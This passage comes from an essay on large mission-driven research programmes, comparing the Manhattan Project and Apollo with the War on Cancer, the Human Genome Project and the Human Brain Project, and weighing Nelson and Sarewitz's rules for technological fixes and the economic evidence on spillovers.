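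The drawback was that the two craft would have to find each other around the Moon, where nobody could rescue the crew if they failed. No one had yet managed a rendezvous even around Earth. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, campaigned for the plan and bypassed his superiors in November 1961 to promote it. Wernher von Braun's rocket centre, which had preferred Earth orbit rendezvous, backed the plan in June 1962, and NASA announced its choice in July. Kennedy's science adviser still objected, so the agency studied the options again before confirming its decision in November. Astronauts in the Gemini programme then practised rendezvous near Earth, and two of their craft first met in December 1965.

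NASA could narrow its options mostly on paper because engineers can calculate orbits and fuel loads quite accurately. Groves could not calculate whether a diffusion barrier would clog, so he had to build the plants to find out. Roosevelt's government was willing to pay for failures to save months. A funder with less money or less urgency would probably have tested the methods one after another.

### Money, people and control

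The costs and shares of national spending below come from the Congressional Research Service, and NASA's workforce from Kantor and Whalley.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $2.2 billion, 1942–46 ($22 billion in 2008 dollars) | $19.4 billion, 1960–73 ($98 billion in 2008 dollars) |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1% | 2.2% |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
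| Workforce at the peak | About 125,000, in 1944 | About 411,000, in 1965, for all of NASA |
| End state | A bomb that works | A landing and a safe return |
| Date | None in public; the first estimate ran to 1944 | Before the end of the 1960s |
| Customer | The US government | The US government |

Kantor and Whalley put NASA's share of the federal budget at 4.4% in 1966. That figure covers satellites and other programmes as well as Apollo, though people often say that Apollo alone took more than 4%.

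The Manhattan Project's final cost was some fifteen times its first estimate of about $148 million. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check" for a project they knew almost nothing about. This is a poor precedent for a public mission, because the secrecy that let Groves move quickly also prevented outsiders from asking whether the overrun was reasonable.

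NASA had to win Apollo's budget in public every year. Private contractors employed about 90% of NASA's workforce in 1965, and ten firms received nearly 70% of the contract money. Politicians complained that so few states benefited, and NASA replied that it chose contractors for competence. NASA's own staff had to understand the work well enough to supervise it. They demanded that firms accustomed to mass production, where some faults were tolerable, get each part right the first time.

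Kennedy chose the Moon partly because the United States could get there first. After the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit in April 1961, Kennedy asked his vice-president to find a space programme that promised dramatic results and that the country could win. Governments can seldom choose which social problems to tackle on that basis. Roosevelt pursued the atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one. That fear had mostly gone by the end of 1944, when Allied intelligence found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The Manhattan Project continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. The project's goal was a working bomb, and its plan didn't call for stopping if the threat disappeared first.

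Both projects took resources from other work, though nobody has fully accounted for how much. Copper was so scarce during the war that the Treasury lent the electromagnetic plant more than 13,000 tonnes of silver for its magnets. Apollo competed for scientists and engineers in peacetime. Philip Abelson, who had developed thermal diffusion for the Navy and later edited the journal *Science*, told senators in 1963 that the space programme was drawing talent away from much of science and medicine.

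### The Moon and the ghetto

Americans in the 1960s and 1970s often asked why a country that could land people on the Moon could not fix its poor inner-city neighbourhoods. Richard Nelson argued in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) that a lack of political will, a common answer, was only part of the explanation, because even a determined government might not know what to do.

Nelson examined three kinds of advice that governments received. Policy analysts compared the costs and benefits of the options, scholars of organisation asked who should run a service, and scientists and engineers proposed more research. Each tended to address only part of a problem. Day care, one of his cases, shows why. A government might pay for it so that mothers can take jobs, or so that young children learn more, and these aims call for different staff at different cost. Laboratory research can do little for either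 aim, and an analyst cannot find the best option until people agree on what the service is for.

Many people thought the Moon landing was a waste of money, but there was no comparable dispute about what it meant for an astronaut to land and come home. Nelson later gave more weight to the fact that practical knowledge grows faster in some fields than in others. Engineers can build on one another's tested designs, but teachers who copy a successful school often don't get the same results.

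### Three rules for technological fixes

In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar at Arizona State University, turned this line of thought into three rules, which they published in *Nature* as *Three rules for technological fixes*. According to Hill, their main contrast is between vaccinating children and teaching them to read. Research on both is extensive, but it has improved vaccination much more than the teaching of reading.

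The first rule is that the technology itself must contain most of the link between cause and effect. A measles vaccine that has been kept cold makes children immune whether the clinic is run well or badly. A reading scheme depends on the teacher, the class and the home, so the same books can work well in one school and poorly in another.

The second rule requires a widely accepted way to judge results. Health officials can count measles cases, but teachers disagree about whether a reading test should measure sounding out words, understanding a story or wanting to read more. A teaching method may do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

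The third rule is that research is most likely to be decisive when it improves an existing standardised technical core. Vaccine makers have had one since the eighteenth century, which is to expose the body to a harmless version of a germ or something close to it. They can change the ingredients or the dose and compare the new vaccine with the old. Reading teachers have no such core, so new methods often replace older ones without building on them.

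The Manhattan Project easily meets the first two rules but fits the third poorly, since there was no atomic bomb to improve in 1942. Apollo fits the third rule better because rockets already existed. The rule is probably best read as a warning about cost, since a government can sometimes make up for a missing technical core by funding several approaches at once. Vaccination doesn't fully meet the rules either, because even the best vaccine does nothing for a child whose parents refuse it. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz later proposed using the rules as a formal procedure for screening technologies within a wider process of choosing policy. That limited role seems right, because a technology can pass all three rules and still be a poor use of money.

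### Why climate policy needs another model

Sarewitz and Nelson thought that machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air nearly met their rules. These machines work regardless of what drivers, farmers and power companies do, and engineers can measure how much gas they collect. Replacing the world's energy systems is a different kind of task. In *Technology policy and global warming*, Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010) argued that modelling a climate programme on the Manhattan Project or Apollo would be a mistake.

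Their main reason is that the government developed the bomb and the lunar lander for its own use, so neither had to compete on price. Low-carbon technology will spread only if millions of buyers choose it over equipment that already works and whose faults they know. Early versions are often expensive and unreliable, and improve only as people use them, so a programme that ends with a successful prototype stops too soon. Because fossil fuel prices don't include the damage the fuels cause, Mowery and colleagues also wanted a carbon tax or a cap on emissions alongside the research. Such policies threaten established industries, which will resist them far more than anyone resisted the development of the lunar lander.

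Air capture avoids some of these difficulties, but somebody would still have to pay to run thousands of machines for decades, and captured carbon dioxide has few natural buyers. In practice, governments would have to pay for most of it or make polluters do so, which would bring back the political fight that the technology was supposed to avoid.

Policymakers generally regard American federal energy research as less successful than the Manhattan Project and Apollo, although it received comparable sums. From 1975 to 1980, after the first oil crisis, federal spending on it averaged $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's average. Over 35 years it came to $118 billion, more than Apollo. The Congressional Research Service points to conflicting goals, since the new technologies had to be diverse, commercially viable and clean, and to private buyers who could decline to buy them.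 Much of the funding also ended when oil prices fell in the 1980s. In 2009 the House of Representatives rejected, by 256 votes to 172, a bill for a "New Manhattan Project" on energy that listed seven separate goals, from cheaper biofuel to nuclear fusion.

Mowery and colleagues looked for better models in agriculture, medicine and computing. American farm research, which took 39% of federal research spending in 1940, was spread across the states. Its advisers took new seeds and methods to farmers and reported farmers' problems to researchers, though established producers also steered the research towards their short-term interests. In computing, military agencies paid high prices for early chips and often required the winning firm to share its know-how with a second supplier. From these cases, Mowery and colleagues recommended stable funding, several competing agencies, trials in ordinary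 use and wide access to the results, with a central body to set broad priorities and check progress. They had less confidence in prizes, which need a precise target and tend to reward a single breakthrough.

They also cite a warning that "mission mode" suits only problems where the way forward is relatively clear and much development work is needed. On other problems, central decisions can suppress new ideas. Groves avoided this danger by funding rival approaches, but he had a wartime budget and only a few candidates, whereas a climate ministry would have hundreds, in dozens of industries and countries.

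### What the spending did for the economy

Supporters of missions often argue that the spending also makes the rest of the economy more inventive. The best long-run evidence on wartime research concerns the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a civilian agency that spent roughly half a billion dollars on radar, weapons and medicine, and managed the early atomic research before the Army took over. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) traced the inventions the agency funded to particular counties and technical fields. They then compared postwar patenting trends where the agency had funded a lot of work with trends where it had funded little.

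The heavily funded places grew into technology clusters with more patents, high-tech start-ups and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Gross and Sampat attribute this mainly to firms and inventors gathering near one another and building on each other's work. The agency wanted results quickly and chose strong laboratories, such as those at MIT, so some of these places might have prospered anyway. A comparison of pre-war trends makes this less of a concern but doesn't rule it out. Patent counts also leave out inventions that firms kept secret, and some counties may have gained partly at the expense of others. A more important limitation for mission policy is that the agency worked on hundreds of military problems at once, so its record supports generous funding of applied research in a crisis, but only indirectly supports organising research around one goal.

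NASA also picked contractors that already had promising technology, so a simple comparison would attribute to the agency growth that would have happened anyway. To address this, Kantor and Whalley searched American patents from before 1958 for technical language similar to that in declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology. They used the matches to identify which industries in which counties happened to have relevant skills before the space race began. They then compared those places with others, and space industries with other industries, before and after 1958. The data cover 19 industries in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

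Manufacturing output, employment and investment grew faster in the places most affected by the space race. Each dollar paid to NASA contractors raised manufacturing value added by about $1.60, which is close to typical estimates for government spending of any kind, which run to about $2. Neighbouring firms did not become noticeably more productive. Inventors moved towards the space centres, but too few moved to make the national effect much smaller than the local one. The 2023 version of the study called the effects on space industries "meaningful", while *Moonshot*, the published article (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), reports "only modest economic effects". Florida State University (2026) quotes Kantor as saying that the geopolitical benefits were real but the economic ones were far more targeted than people assume.

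These figures leave out NASA's spending at universities and its own research centres, technology that spread abroad, and anything outside manufacturing. Benefits that reach every county at once, such as better weather forecasts from satellites, are also hard to detect by comparing counties. The true spillovers could therefore be larger, but showing this would require other evidence. Kantor and Whalley don't try to judge whether the space race was worth the money, as Astronomy magazine notes. That would require valuing being the first to reach the Moon and estimating what 400,000 people would otherwise have done.

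## The War on Cancer

On 23 December 1971 President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which expanded American cancer research and gave its managers new powers. Journalists called it the War on Cancer. The National Cancer Institute (NCI), which Congress had set up in 1937, was responsible for the work. It is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Supporters compared the task to building the atomic bomb and reaching the Moon, but the basic science behind those projects was largely settled when they began, whereas nobody in 1971 could explain what turns a healthy cell into a cancer.

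### Mary Lasker's campaign

In *Cancer Crusade*, Rettig (1977) credits the idea of the War on Cancer mainly to Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research since the 1940s. NIH's budget grew fast until the late 1960s and then slowed. Lasker wanted to restore that growth, especially for cancer, and to get treatments sooner. In an interview held by Columbia University, she complained that NIH wanted to be a storehouse of basic research and had decided that helping patients was not its job. In December 1969, her committee paid for full-page newspaper advertisements headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer" (KFF Health News, *The War on Cancer at 50*).

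Lasker's optimism rested largely on childhood leukaemia. Before chemotherapy, median survival with the acute form was four months. By the early 1970s it was three years at many clinics, and some children had lived more than five years without signs of the disease. Lasker expected doctors to repeat this with other cancers. But leukaemia starts in the blood-forming cells, and drugs worked much less well against solid tumours, which make up most cancers. Early surgery was still the best treatment for those.

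In 1970 Senator Ralph Yarborough persuaded the Senate to appoint a panel on "the conquest of cancer". Lasker largely chose its members, and Benno Schmidt, an investment banker, chaired it. The panel wanted a national plan and a new cancer agency outside NIH. It also wanted $400 million for cancer research in fiscal 1972, up from $230 million the year before, and at least $800 million by fiscal 1976.

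Yarborough had already lost his seat when the panel reported, so Senator Edward Kennedy took up the cause. Nixon had planned to cut the cancer budget, according to Retro Report's *The War on Cancer*. But Kennedy looked like a possible opponent in the 1972 election, and Nixon did not want to leave him such a popular issue. In January 1971 Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million and for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon". Lasker's friend who wrote the Ann Landers advice column told readers to contact Congress, and about 250,000 did. The Senate passed its bill by 79 votes to 1 and the House by 350 to 5.

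A small group of private citizens had chosen the problem, against the wishes of NIH and most medical scientists. Americans feared cancer more than any other disease, so the choice fits the critics' worry that popularity decides which missions get funded. But cancer was also an important problem, causing about one death in six, second only to heart disease. Scientists, however, may not have been ready to solve it.

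### What scientists objected to

Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push* quotes Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia's cancer research institute, comparing the plan to attempting a Moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". Many of his colleagues thought progress would come from scientists who followed their own questions, possibly in fields with no obvious link to cancer. The doctors who advised the government on postwar research in 1945 had also argued that "discovery cannot be achieved by directive."

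The proposed separate agency was almost as unpopular. In March 1971, the geneticist and Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg withdrew his support for the programme and told the Senate that one agency should fund all health research (The Examiner, *Separate Agency on Cancer Hit*). James Shannon, who had run NIH during its years of rapid growth, also opposed taking NCI out of it.

Schmidt recalled in 1995 that scientists had accused his panel of taking money from other diseases and of planning to waste it on applied research before anyone had the basic knowledge. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* says neither charge was true, though Schmidt sat on the hospital's board. Schmidt did want more basic research, but Lasker was less patient. When James Holland, a leukaemia specialist and ally, told her they needed basic science, she replied that they needed "medicine for the people".

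### What the Act changed

Congress compromised by keeping NCI inside NIH but giving it direct access to the White House. Under *The National Cancer Act of 1971*, the president appoints NCI's director, who sends a budget request directly to the president. The head of NIH may comment on the request but can't change it. A new three-member President's Cancer Panel, with Schmidt as its first chairman, had to report any delays to the president at once. NCI could also set up 15 new centres for clinical research and training.

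Congress authorised about $1.6 billion over three years, including $90 million for cancer control programmes with state health agencies. An authorisation only caps the money Congress can later vote, but the National Cancer Institute's funds did rise from $180 million in 1970 to $699 million in 1975, according to a report by the president's panel. Some of the increase came before the Act, because Congress had approved Nixon's extra $100 million in May 1971.

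The War on Cancer had a goal, a budget and a coordinator, but the Act didn't define success or set an end date. It required NCI's director to write a yearly report and a plan for the next five years. The Act's stated purpose is to "advance the national effort against cancer", and Congress named no death rate or survival rate at which the effort would be complete.

Scientists kept arguing about what the money displaced. In June 1974 the Nobel laureates Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria said on national television that the cancer programme was taking money from basic research. The Cancer Letter's *National TV Attack On Cancer Program Gets Response From Schmidt* (1974) reported that some members of NCI's own advisory board agreed with Kornberg. Two years later the president's panel was also hearing the opposite complaint, that NCI spent too much on basic research and too little on treatment.

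### The search for cancer viruses

The most ambitious attempt to plan cancer research began before the Act. In 1911 Peyton Rous ground up a chicken's tumour, removed the cells and injected the remaining fluid into healthy chickens, which developed tumours because the fluid contained a virus. Few cancer researchers took an interest until 1953, when other laboratories confirmed that Ludwik Gross had produced leukaemia in mice in a similar way. Over the next few years, virologists found several more cancer-causing viruses, including one that caused 23 types of tumour in hamsters. Some virologists came to think that viruses caused most human cancer, in which case a vaccine might prevent it.

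Congress gave NCI an extra $1 million for research on viruses and cancer in 1958, and in 1964 NCI started what became the Special Virus Cancer Program. Its official aim, which was more cautious than the enthusiasts' hopes, was to find out whether viruses caused any human cancers and, if so, to develop a vaccine or other means of control.

Carl Baker, who helped run the programme and later directed NCI, describes how it worked in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*. Laboratories were working with mislabelled cells and contaminated cultures, which made their results hard to compare, so NCI hired contractors to produce standard cells, viruses, antibodies and animals. Baker and his colleagues also planned the research, using a method they called the Convergence Technique, in which they set goals centrally and pursued them through contracts.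 *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) traces these methods to the Cold War defence industry.

This planning could end a line of research that failed. Robert Huebner, a leading figure in the programme, had become interested in adenoviruses because some of them caused tumours in newborn hamsters. His collaborators tested cancer patients for signs of the same viruses and found none. One of them recalls in the memoir *Steve Oroszlan* that they could not justify more work on adenoviruses and moved to viruses that cause tumours in chickens and mice. A scientist with an ordinary grant might have taken longer to give up on adenoviruses.

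### The Zinder committee

By 1973 so many scientists were complaining about the virus programme that NCI's advisory board asked a committee under the biologist Norton Zinder to review it. The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* set out the committee's findings in March 1974. Most contract reviewers also held large contracts, and until June 1973 some had sat on the committee that reviewed their own. Contract renewal was almost automatic, which Zinder's committee blamed for some of the poor research. The committee wrote that the programme's goals had become fuzzy while its budget grew, with "its existence justifying its further existence".

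The programme had distributed $42 million through 131 contracts, roughly $320,000 each, in a year when NCI gave $7 million to about 100 other virology grants, roughly $70,000 each. NCI replied, in a response that the Cancer History Project reproduces, that the contracts supported about 600 professionals, who with their trainees and technicians had produced 1,183 publications in a year. The contracts therefore cost about $70,000 per professional, so the contractors may not have been as lavishly funded as they looked. This does not answer the complaint about conflicts of interest. NCI also argued that the law left it little choice but to use contracts, because it could not specify the work in a grant.

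Zinder's committee thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers, and it did not object to the size of the budget. But it wanted NCI to phase out every contract over three years and let anyone compete for the money, with outside scientists in the majority on the review groups. It also wanted NCI to keep supplying standard materials, which ordinary grant reviewers would never have funded. The advisory board adopted these recommendations.

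### Retroviruses and oncogenes

After the reforms of 1974, the newsletter ran a report headed *Anticancer Vaccine Trials Due in Three-Four Years*. The programme ended in 1978 without a vaccine or a confirmed human cancer virus, and a new explanation of cancer emerged instead.

The viruses that Rous and Gross had studied are now called retroviruses. They carry their genes as RNA. In 1970 two laboratories discovered reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that copies this RNA into DNA, which the virus then inserts into the cell's chromosomes. Fan (2011) explains in *Cell Transformation by RNA Viruses* that researchers could also use the enzyme to make probes that stick to matching stretches of DNA, at a time when they had no other way to study single genes in animal cells.

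In 1976 Dominique Stehelin, Harold Varmus, Michael Bishop and Peter Vogt made a probe for *src*, the gene that allows Rous's virus to cause tumours. The probe matched DNA from healthy chickens that had never had the virus, so the virus must have picked up the gene from a chicken cell. This meant that normal cells contain genes that can cause cancer if they are damaged or changed, even without a virus. Researchers call the harmful versions oncogenes. Vogt (2026) notes in *Cancer Genes* that several oncogenes later became targets for cancer drugs.

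How much credit the planned programme deserves for the discovery of oncogenes is disputed. Historians have usually described oncogenes as a break with the virus theory, but Scheffler and Aviles argue that the programme's own changes in method and theory led to the discovery. Baker quotes James Watson, who said in 1982 that the public was wrong to think the programme had failed. NCI scientists also credit it with much of the knowledge that allowed them to identify HIV, another retrovirus, as the cause of AIDS. These witnesses know the subject well, but most of them worked at NCI or advised it. University scientists with ordinary grants also did much of the crucial work, and they might have found oncogenes without the programme's supplies, though more slowly.

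The original hypothesis that viruses cause human cancer was partly right. Viruses may cause as many as one in five human cancers, according to *Making a virtue of necessity*. Researchers identified a human leukaemia virus in 1980 and found two types of human papillomavirus in cervical cancer in 1983. Vaccines against papillomavirus and hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer, now prevent some cancers, as the programme's founders had hoped. But the planners had focused most on viruses like those that cause tumours in animals.

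### The promises of 1976, 2000 and 2015

The War on Cancer's first deadline came from campaign advertisements, which suggested that scientists could cure cancer by 1976, in time for the country's 200th birthday. Nixon did not promise this, and in his *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971* he called medical research "a notoriously uncertain enterprise". But he had also invited comparison with the Moon landing, which had met its deadline, and many people inferred that a cure could arrive on schedule too.

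By 1975 television reporters were asking what the spending had achieved, and some critics called the programme a medical Vietnam. This impatience did not end the programme. Congress had never set a deadline, so it had no formal occasion to decide whether to continue.

NCI set a more careful target in the mid-1980s. It thought less smoking, better diets and other measures could cut cancer deaths by as much as half by 2000. Kaluzny and O'Brien (2020) write in *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey* that NCI did too little to change smoking rates much. By 2000 the death rate had fallen by less than a tenth from its peak. NCI had at least specified what had to change, so people could see where the plan had gone wrong.

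NCI's next goal was vaguer and far bolder. In 2003 its director, Andrew von Eschenbach, announced the goal of eliminating suffering and death due to cancer by 2015. He thought doctors could prevent some cancers and turn others into conditions people lived with, even if they couldn't cure every patient, and he wanted new laboratory findings to reach patients faster. In 2006 he left to run the Food and Drug Administration, and his successor had to find savings. About 596,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015. A deadline twelve years away is easy to announce because the official who sets it will seldom still be in the job when it arrives.

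### Counting the deaths

The number of cancer deaths is a poor measure of progress because cancer mostly kills older people. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 in every 100,000 people over 65 die of cancer each year, and 50 in every 100,000 younger people. If 10% of the population is over 65, the overall rate is 145 per 100,000. If 20% is over 65, the rate rises to 240, although the death rate in each age group is unchanged. To remove this effect, statisticians calculate the age-adjusted rate, which is what the rate would have been if the mix of ages had stayed the same.

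Survival figures can mislead too. A woman whose doctors find a tumour at 67 and who dies at 70 has survived three years. If a scan had found the same tumour at 64 and she had still died at 70, she would count as a five-year survivor even though she had lived no longer.

John Bailar, who had led cancer prevention research at the National Cancer Institute, preferred to measure progress by age-adjusted mortality for all cancers together. In 1986 he and Elaine Smith showed that this rate had risen between 1950 and 1982, and concluded that the country was losing the war. In 1997 he and Heather Gornik found that the rate in 1994 was still 6% higher than in 1970, although it had dropped by 1% since 1991. They thought new treatments had done little to reduce deaths and wanted more of the money to go to prevention.

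Much of the increase came from lung cancer. The National Academies' *The Struggle Against Cancer* points out that the figures looked considerably better without it. Lung cancer usually appears decades after people start smoking, so the deaths of the 1980s largely resulted from smoking in the 1950s, and no research programme begun in 1971 could have prevented most of them. Bailar's measure was therefore a harsh test of the research, though it was a fair test of what politicians had promised the public.

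Cancer death rates rose by 0.4% a year from 1973 to 1990, then fell by 0.5% a year from 1990 to 1995 and later fell faster. By 2022 the age-adjusted rate was about 34% below its 1991 peak, and nearly 4.5 million deaths had been avoided, according to the American Cancer Society's statistics for 2025. The society still expected some 618,000 Americans to die of cancer in 2025. Death rates from colorectal, cervical and prostate cancer have more than halved, but most people with pancreatic cancer still die within a few years.

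### Smoking, screening and treatment

In a 2024 paper, Katrina Goddard of the National Cancer Institute and her colleagues used statistical models to estimate that the United States avoided 5.94 million deaths from breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate cancer between 1975 and 2020. Of these, 3.45 million were lung cancer deaths, 98% of which were avoided because people smoked less. Their figures imply that less smoking accounted for about 57% of all the deaths avoided, screening for 23% and better treatment for 20%.

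Treatment's share of the deaths avoided would be higher if the study had included leukaemia, lymphoma and testicular cancer, where treatment has made the most difference. Treatment also accounted for about three-quarters of the breast cancer deaths avoided. The benefit of screening varies greatly by type of cancer. In a large NCI trial that began in 1991, screening reduced deaths from colorectal cancer by 26% but had no significant effect on deaths from prostate, lung or ovarian cancer.

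The National Cancer Act of 1971 deserves little credit for the largest share of the decline in cancer deaths, which came from reduced smoking. The Surgeon General's report on smoking and health had come out seven years earlier, in 1964. Otis Brawley, then chief medical officer of the American Cancer Society, told Retro Report that the report might have done more than the Act to reduce deaths. NCI later funded tobacco research, but the War on Cancer was slow to address smoking. In November 1973, NCI's advisory board passed a resolution on smoking and lung cancer and asked for publicity, but by the following March the White House had lost or overlooked it.

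The Pap test for cervical cancer and chemotherapy for childhood leukaemia were also in use before 1971. The Act's clearest results are the extra money, the cancer centres and a national system for tracking cases and survival, which NCI started in 1973. The Act also contributed to drugs based on oncogenes, though these arrived at least 25 years later and came from unplanned research. According to the National Academies, NCI eventually put most of its effort into basic research after several early demonstration programmes had disappointing results. Even the gains that the money helped to produce are therefore weak evidence for organising research around a goal, since much of the money went to the kind of science the Act's opponents had wanted.

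Nobody can observe how cancer death rates would have changed without the Act. Death rates have also fallen in other rich countries that passed no such law, which suggests that the United States would have made much of this progress anyway. But those countries could use American discoveries, so the comparison probably understates the value of the research.

### The Cancer Moonshot

President Obama revived the comparison in January 2016, when he put Vice-President Joe Biden in charge of a "Cancer Moonshot" meant to achieve ten years' progress in five. That December Congress provided $1.8 billion over seven years, or about a twentieth of NCI's budget each year. Scientists welcomed the money but were uneasy about the name. Craig Thompson, then head of Memorial Sloan Kettering, gave much the same reason as Spiegelman had. The goal was also impossible to check, because nobody could say how much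 progress a normal decade would have brought.

When Biden relaunched the Moonshot as president in February 2022, he set a measurable target of cutting the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half within 25 years. This requires a fall of about 2.7% a year. Between 1991 and 2022 the rate fell by an average of about 1.3% a year, and at that pace it would fall by less than 30% by 2047. Meredith Shiels and colleagues at NCI found that the decline had reached 2.3% a year between 2016 and 2019, mainly because lung cancer deaths fell. To keep up that pace as the benefit from less smoking runs out, doctors would need to do much better against cancers such as pancreatic and liver cancer.

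The money from the 2016 law ran out in fiscal 2023, and Congress has not renewed it, so projects that began under the Moonshot have had to rely on NCI's ordinary budget. Biden left office in January 2025, and his target was never written into law. Later that year the Trump administration proposed cutting NIH's budget by about 40%, but Congress did not accept the cut. The target date is 2047, but annual death rates will show well before then whether the decline is close to 2.7% a year.

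## The Human Genome Project and the Human Brain Project

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, aimed to read the full sequence of human DNA, a clear end state that the War on Cancer lacked. It finished early and slightly under budget. The Human Brain Project, which the EU funded from 2013 to 2023, began with a promise to simulate the whole human brain on a supercomputer, but it gave up the simulation and built a research service instead. Both were large, expensive projects that angered many of the scientists they were supposed to help.

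### The case against reading the genome

DNA is a long chain made of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A human genome has about 3 billion of these letters. NIH's *Human Genome Project* dates the methods for reading them to the mid-1970s. In 1977 a group in Cambridge published the sequence of a small virus, about 5,400 letters long. By 1990 the longest finished sequence, from another virus, had about 230,000.

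When American scientists began discussing sequencing the whole human genome in the mid-1980s, the biologist Walter Gilbert estimated the cost at about a dollar a letter, or $3 billion. Many of his colleagues were appalled. Most of them ran small laboratories on investigator-initiated grants, and they expected the project to take money from those grants. They also thought much of it would be wasted, because genes make up only a small part of the sequence and nobody knew whether the rest did anything. The geneticist David Botstein warned against indenturing young scientists to a task he compared with the space shuttle.

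The National Research Council, which advises the American government, gave the question to a committee that included Botstein and other sceptics. Its chairman, Bruce Alberts, had written in defence of small science. In 1988 the committee backed the project with changes. It recommended that researchers first map the genome and make sequencing cheaper, and that they practise on simpler organisms such as yeast and worms. It suggested $200 million a year in new money for 15 years.

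These changes benefited many of the objectors, since a geneticist who studied yeast would have a useful sequence within a few years. Some biologists still organised letters to Congress against the project in 1990. The genome programme never received more than about 2% of NIH's budget, though that doesn't establish whether it reduced funding for small grants.

### A price for every letter

Congress began funding the project in 1990 and set 2005 as the target date, according to the *Human Genome Project FAQ* of the National Human Genome Research Institute, the part of NIH that led the work. The managers divided the 15 years into five-year plans with numerical targets. The first plan aimed to cut the cost of sequencing from several dollars a letter to 50 cents, which would reduce the cost of the whole genome from $15 billion (at $5 a letter) to $1.5 billion. By late 2002 the price was below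 9 cents a letter, or about $270 million for the genome. Early progress was so fast that the managers replaced the first plan in 1993, before it was due to end. They set new targets again in 1998.

Sequencing machines could read only about 500 letters of a chromosome at a time, so researchers copied the DNA, broke the copies at random and used the overlaps to put the fragments back in order. Planners could calculate how much work this would take. If laboratories read each letter *c* times on average, a fraction of about *e*⁻ᶜ remains unread by chance. Reading the genome eight times over takes 48 million fragments and misses about 0.03% of it, or a million letters. A manager who knew how many fragments the laboratories had read that month could therefore estimate when they would finish and what it would cost.

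### Competition from Celera

In May 1998 Craig Venter, a former NIH biologist, announced that a new company, soon named Celera, would sequence the genome in three years for about a tenth of the public project's budget. The public laboratories were cutting the genome into pieces of roughly 150,000 letters, working out where each piece belonged, and then breaking up and reading one piece at a time. Celera planned to break up the whole genome at once and have computers reassemble it. This was faster, but it was riskier because human DNA is full of repeated passages, and a fragment of a repeat could belong in many places. Venter's team had already used the method to sequence a bacterium.

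Celera also intended to charge for access to its data, while the public laboratories released theirs every day. The public project responded by moving its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and deciding to produce a rough draft first. That draft was ready in June 2000, a year ahead of schedule according to the US Department of Energy's *Research Goals*. The public project and Celera announced their drafts at the same White House ceremony.

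Competition from Celera made the Human Genome Project faster. It didn't show which sequencing method was better, because Celera used the public data in its own assembly. The public funder had mostly committed itself to one method, and a company it had not chosen supplied the other, so the funder deserves little credit for both being tried.

### What "complete" meant

On 14 April 2003 NHGRI (2003) announced that the project had achieved all its goals more than two years early. This was measured against the original deadline; the project finished about eight months ahead of the deadline its managers set in 1998. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* puts the cost to NIH at about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, compared with an estimate of $3 billion. This figure excludes spending by the Wellcome Trust, a British charity whose laboratory near Cambridge produced about a third of the sequence.

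The FAQ also repeats an estimate by Battelle, a research firm, that every dollar of federal investment had returned $178 by 2012. This is a poor measure of the project's value because it credits the project with the output of a whole industry, including work that would have happened anyway.

The finished sequence covered a little over 90% of the genome, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. It covered about 99% of the regions that contain genes, which biologists most wanted, at an accuracy of 99.99%. Most of the gaps were long repetitive stretches, such as those around the centromere, the narrow point of a chromosome. The formula for unread letters did not apply to these gaps because they weren't due to chance, and millions more short fragments would not have put identical repeats in order. In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium filled the gaps with machines that read many thousands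 of letters at a time, adding nearly 200 million letters.

The Human Genome Project's 2003 sequence was described as complete although parts of the genome were missing. But the project had published its definition of "finished", and other scientists could see roughly how much was missing and where.

### A brain in a supercomputer

In a 2009 public talk, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, described his plan to simulate the human brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*. Since 2005 his Blue Brain Project had been using an IBM supercomputer to simulate a small column of a rat's cortex. He expected the human version to help test drugs, replace some animal experiments, explain Alzheimer's disease and lead to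 faster computers.

In 2009 the European Commission began setting up a competition for "flagship" projects that would help European industry catch up with the United States in computing. A jury of 25 experts, including at least one neuroscientist, considered six finalists. The Commission kept the jurors' names secret. In January 2013 it announced two winners, the Human Brain Project and a project on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Each was expected to receive about €1 billion over ten years.

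It was unclear from the start what the Human Brain Project had to deliver. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) quotes the grant proposal, which promised to provide a computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Frégnac, a French neuroscientist who took part in the first phase, recalls in *Flagship Afterthoughts* (2023) that most participants never thought a full simulation likely within ten years, and that the contract gave more weight to databases and supercomputers than the winning plan had. The Commission had signed a contract for something closer to a computing service than to the artificial brain the public had heard about.

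### The open letter and the mediation

The Bernstein centres, Germany's network for computational neuroscience, left before the project was funded, after a dispute with Markram over the plan in 2011. In 2014, eighteen laboratories lost their place when Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces perception, memory and thought, from the core of the next phase.

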